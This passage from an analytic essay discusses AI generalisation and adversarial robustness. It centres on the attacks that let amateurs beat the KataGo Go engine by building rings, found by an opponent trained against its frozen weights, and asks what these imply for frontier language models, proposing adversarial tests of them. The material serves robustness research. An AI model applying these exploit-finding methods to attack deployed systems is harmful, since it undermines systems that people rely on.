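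It's less clear how efficient a learner Astra is by Chollet's full definition. The benchmark counts actions within each game, but his definition also takes account of everything the system learned beforehand. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, objects to current models on similar grounds, saying that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet. People also bring a lifetime of experience and whatever evolution has given them, and there is no agreed way to measure these on the same scale as a model's training data.

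### The case for cheap retraining and broad training

Some of these criticisms matter little if retraining takes as few resources as KataGomo's developer estimates. Someone who just wants a good opponent for a new variant could then train another network and ignore the old one's mistakes. Chollet agrees that performance on a task is the right measure when that task is the system's whole purpose.

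This defence works less well for systems that have to operate without supervision, because somebody has to notice a change before they can retrain the system for it. OpenAI Five's developers knew when Dota 2 had changed, but the Pong agent received no warning that its opponent would stop following the ball.

Training a system on more varied situations can prepare it for changes that nobody announces. Adding just two brick positions to its training made the Tic-Tac-Toe engine much better on squares it hadn't trained on. Language models take this approach much further. A change that is new to a chess engine may be an ordinary request to a model trained on text about thousands of games, which can also write code to keep track of the rules.

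Frontier models have also solved long-open problems in mathematics, which they couldn't have done simply by copying training examples. Fried reports that Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, told Musser that Astra lacked a creative spark and that he could do everything it did himself, only more slowly. But he was describing his own use of the model, and new mathematical results are better evidence of what it can do at its best.

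But success in mathematics doesn't show that a model is reliable. A researcher can discard a hundred failed proofs and keep the one that works, since others can check it, whereas a game player has to avoid a losing mistake on every move. So a model may be able to do original mathematics and still make elementary errors when a game's rule changes.

### Is an engine that amateurs can beat superhuman?

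The attacks on KataGo started an argument about this difference between typical and worst-case performance. In early 2023, a forum post called *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argued that people should stop describing Go engines as superhuman, because strong amateurs could beat them. The post originally said that Go was no longer "solved", but readers objected that a game is solved only when its result under perfect play is known, which has never been true of Go on a full board.

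One commenter also called the original title and framing misleading because people had learned the attack from a program that used a significant fraction of KataGo's own training budget, rather than finding it unaided. The post's writer replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that if a player beat Magnus Carlsen with an opening idea a computer had found, we would still say the player won.

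The commenter then imagined someone who could question a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times and train a program to find his weaknesses. It would be doubtful whether that person had really beaten Carlsen. This fairly describes what happened to KataGo, although Pelrine had to understand the method well enough to use it without help. He was also stronger than an ordinary amateur, with a Go rank that the post estimates is roughly equivalent to an international master's title in chess.

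KataGo is clearly superhuman in the sense of being stronger than the best people in normal competition, but the version that Pelrine defeated is not superhuman in the sense that no person can beat it. The same ambiguity arises when a language model scores higher on average than experts on a benchmark, because it may still get some questions wrong that any expert would get right.

### How well people cope with changed tasks

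People don't always adapt well either. Chollet cites research on the puzzle of finding the shortest route through a set of points. People find nearly perfect routes when there are few points. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a simple rule that always moves to the farthest remaining point. Chollet suggests that people solve the usual puzzle with visual abilities that evolved for navigation and help little with the reversed goal.

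Asking people to find a long route resembles the move from Hex to Misère Hex. But people know they are looking for a long route, even if they are bad at finding one, while the Hex network kept choosing moves that served the old goal. A fair comparison should therefore separate understanding a change from being good at the changed task.

The Chess960 results also suggest that people don't always adapt better than AI. Shuffling the pieces hurt the chess-trained transformer much less against people than against engines, probably because the people couldn't use their memorised openings either. But this comparison doesn't directly measure how much a person's play gets worse.

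Rings in Go are a much better example of human flexibility. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* notes that an expert can easily tell novices how to defend against the attack, but that KataGo still lost to new versions of it after training on ring positions for well over a year. This is a large difference in learning efficiency by Chollet's definition, even though KataGo plays ordinary Go far better than the people who learn the defence.

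People may also have exploitable weaknesses, but an attacker can't search for them as they can with KataGo, by copying it, freezing its weights and playing it a million times. A human opponent would get tired, become suspicious and learn from earlier games. Some of the human advantage therefore comes from learning during a match, and researchers could give engines a similar ability. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests defences that update the engine while an attacker is trying to learn how to beat it.

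### From Go engines to frontier models

Wang and colleagues concluded that "improvements in capabilities do not always translate into adequate robustness", and they meant this to apply beyond Go. They had chosen KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so that a successful attack would suggest that many other systems were vulnerable too. The argument has three premises:

1. KataGo makes mistakes that a beginner would avoid, although it is far stronger than any person in normal play.
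2. The cause of these mistakes is something that KataGo shares with frontier models.
3. It should be easier to make a Go engine robust than to make a frontier model robust.

If all three are true, frontier models probably make comparable mistakes, however well they perform on average.

The evidence for KataGo's mistakes is strong, at least for networks up to May 2024. There are good reasons to think Go should be the easier case. An opponent can choose only from a limited set of legal moves, while a language model may receive any text. Go engines also train against an opponent that is trying to win. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go engines could be unusually vulnerable. One possible reason is that an engine's opponent in self-play shares all its blind spots.

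The second premise is the hardest to establish. If self-play is the main cause, we can infer little about language models from KataGo, because they learn first from text that people wrote. But self-play can't explain all the failures in altered games. The Pong agent trained against a simple scripted opponent, and the chess-trained transformer learned from Stockfish's choices in human games. Both did much worse in unfamiliar conditions. These results suggest that the broader cause is that a network can learn a method that works in nearly all its training examples without learning the principle behind them.

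Wu's explanation of the ring problem shows why training may not correct such a method. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he estimated that large rings matter in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. Learning to judge them correctly would therefore barely improve KataGo's results in those games, and would take up capacity that the network could use for something more common. An attacker, however, can try to build a ring in every game, and the adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo by exploiting this flaw.

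The same reasoning applies to any system that learns mainly from typical examples. If a type of question makes up a thousandth of a language model's work, a benchmark of 1,000 typical questions will contain about one question of that type. The model could get every such question wrong and still score 99.9%. Broader training makes many situations less rare, but some will always be rare.

Language models can read instructions and use tools, which the game networks could not. Instructions supply the input that was missing in Misère Hex, and code can apply a new rule consistently, but neither guarantees good judgement. KataGo lost its rings despite having a perfect simulator, and a language model with one must still decide which possibilities are worth examining.

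More thinking time may not be enough either. Even very long searches didn't stop the attack on KataGo, and Wang and colleagues compare KataGo's search to techniques in which a language model generates alternatives and reviews its answers. The comparison is imperfect, because a language model can check its own assumptions in words, while KataGo's search keeps relying on the network that made the mistake.

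Another similarity is that errors can go undetected until someone examines the right situation. KataGo's own estimates did not show that it was losing, and a simulator that lacks a rare tiebreak rule can pass all its tests.

It is less certain that repairs to language models will fail as repairs to KataGo did. The forum post asked whether KataGo had one or two faulty concepts or endlessly many. Later attacks suggest something in between. Most of the effective ones were new versions of the ring, so KataGo had one family of errors that its developers couldn't fully remove. A language model might learn a general lesson from a correction in words, as a novice does. The Go experiments couldn't test this, because nobody could explain the mistake to KataGo.

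Direct tests of frontier models would be more informative than any analogy with Go. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* cites 2024 research in which language models also failed badly on inputs designed to defeat them, but models have changed a great deal since. A closer equivalent to the KataGo experiments would be to choose a familiar game, change one rule, explain the change to a current model and train an opponent specifically to beat that model. The benchmarks for unfamiliar games don't do this. ARC-AGI-3 has no opponent, and the opponents in gg-bench learned by playing against themselves.
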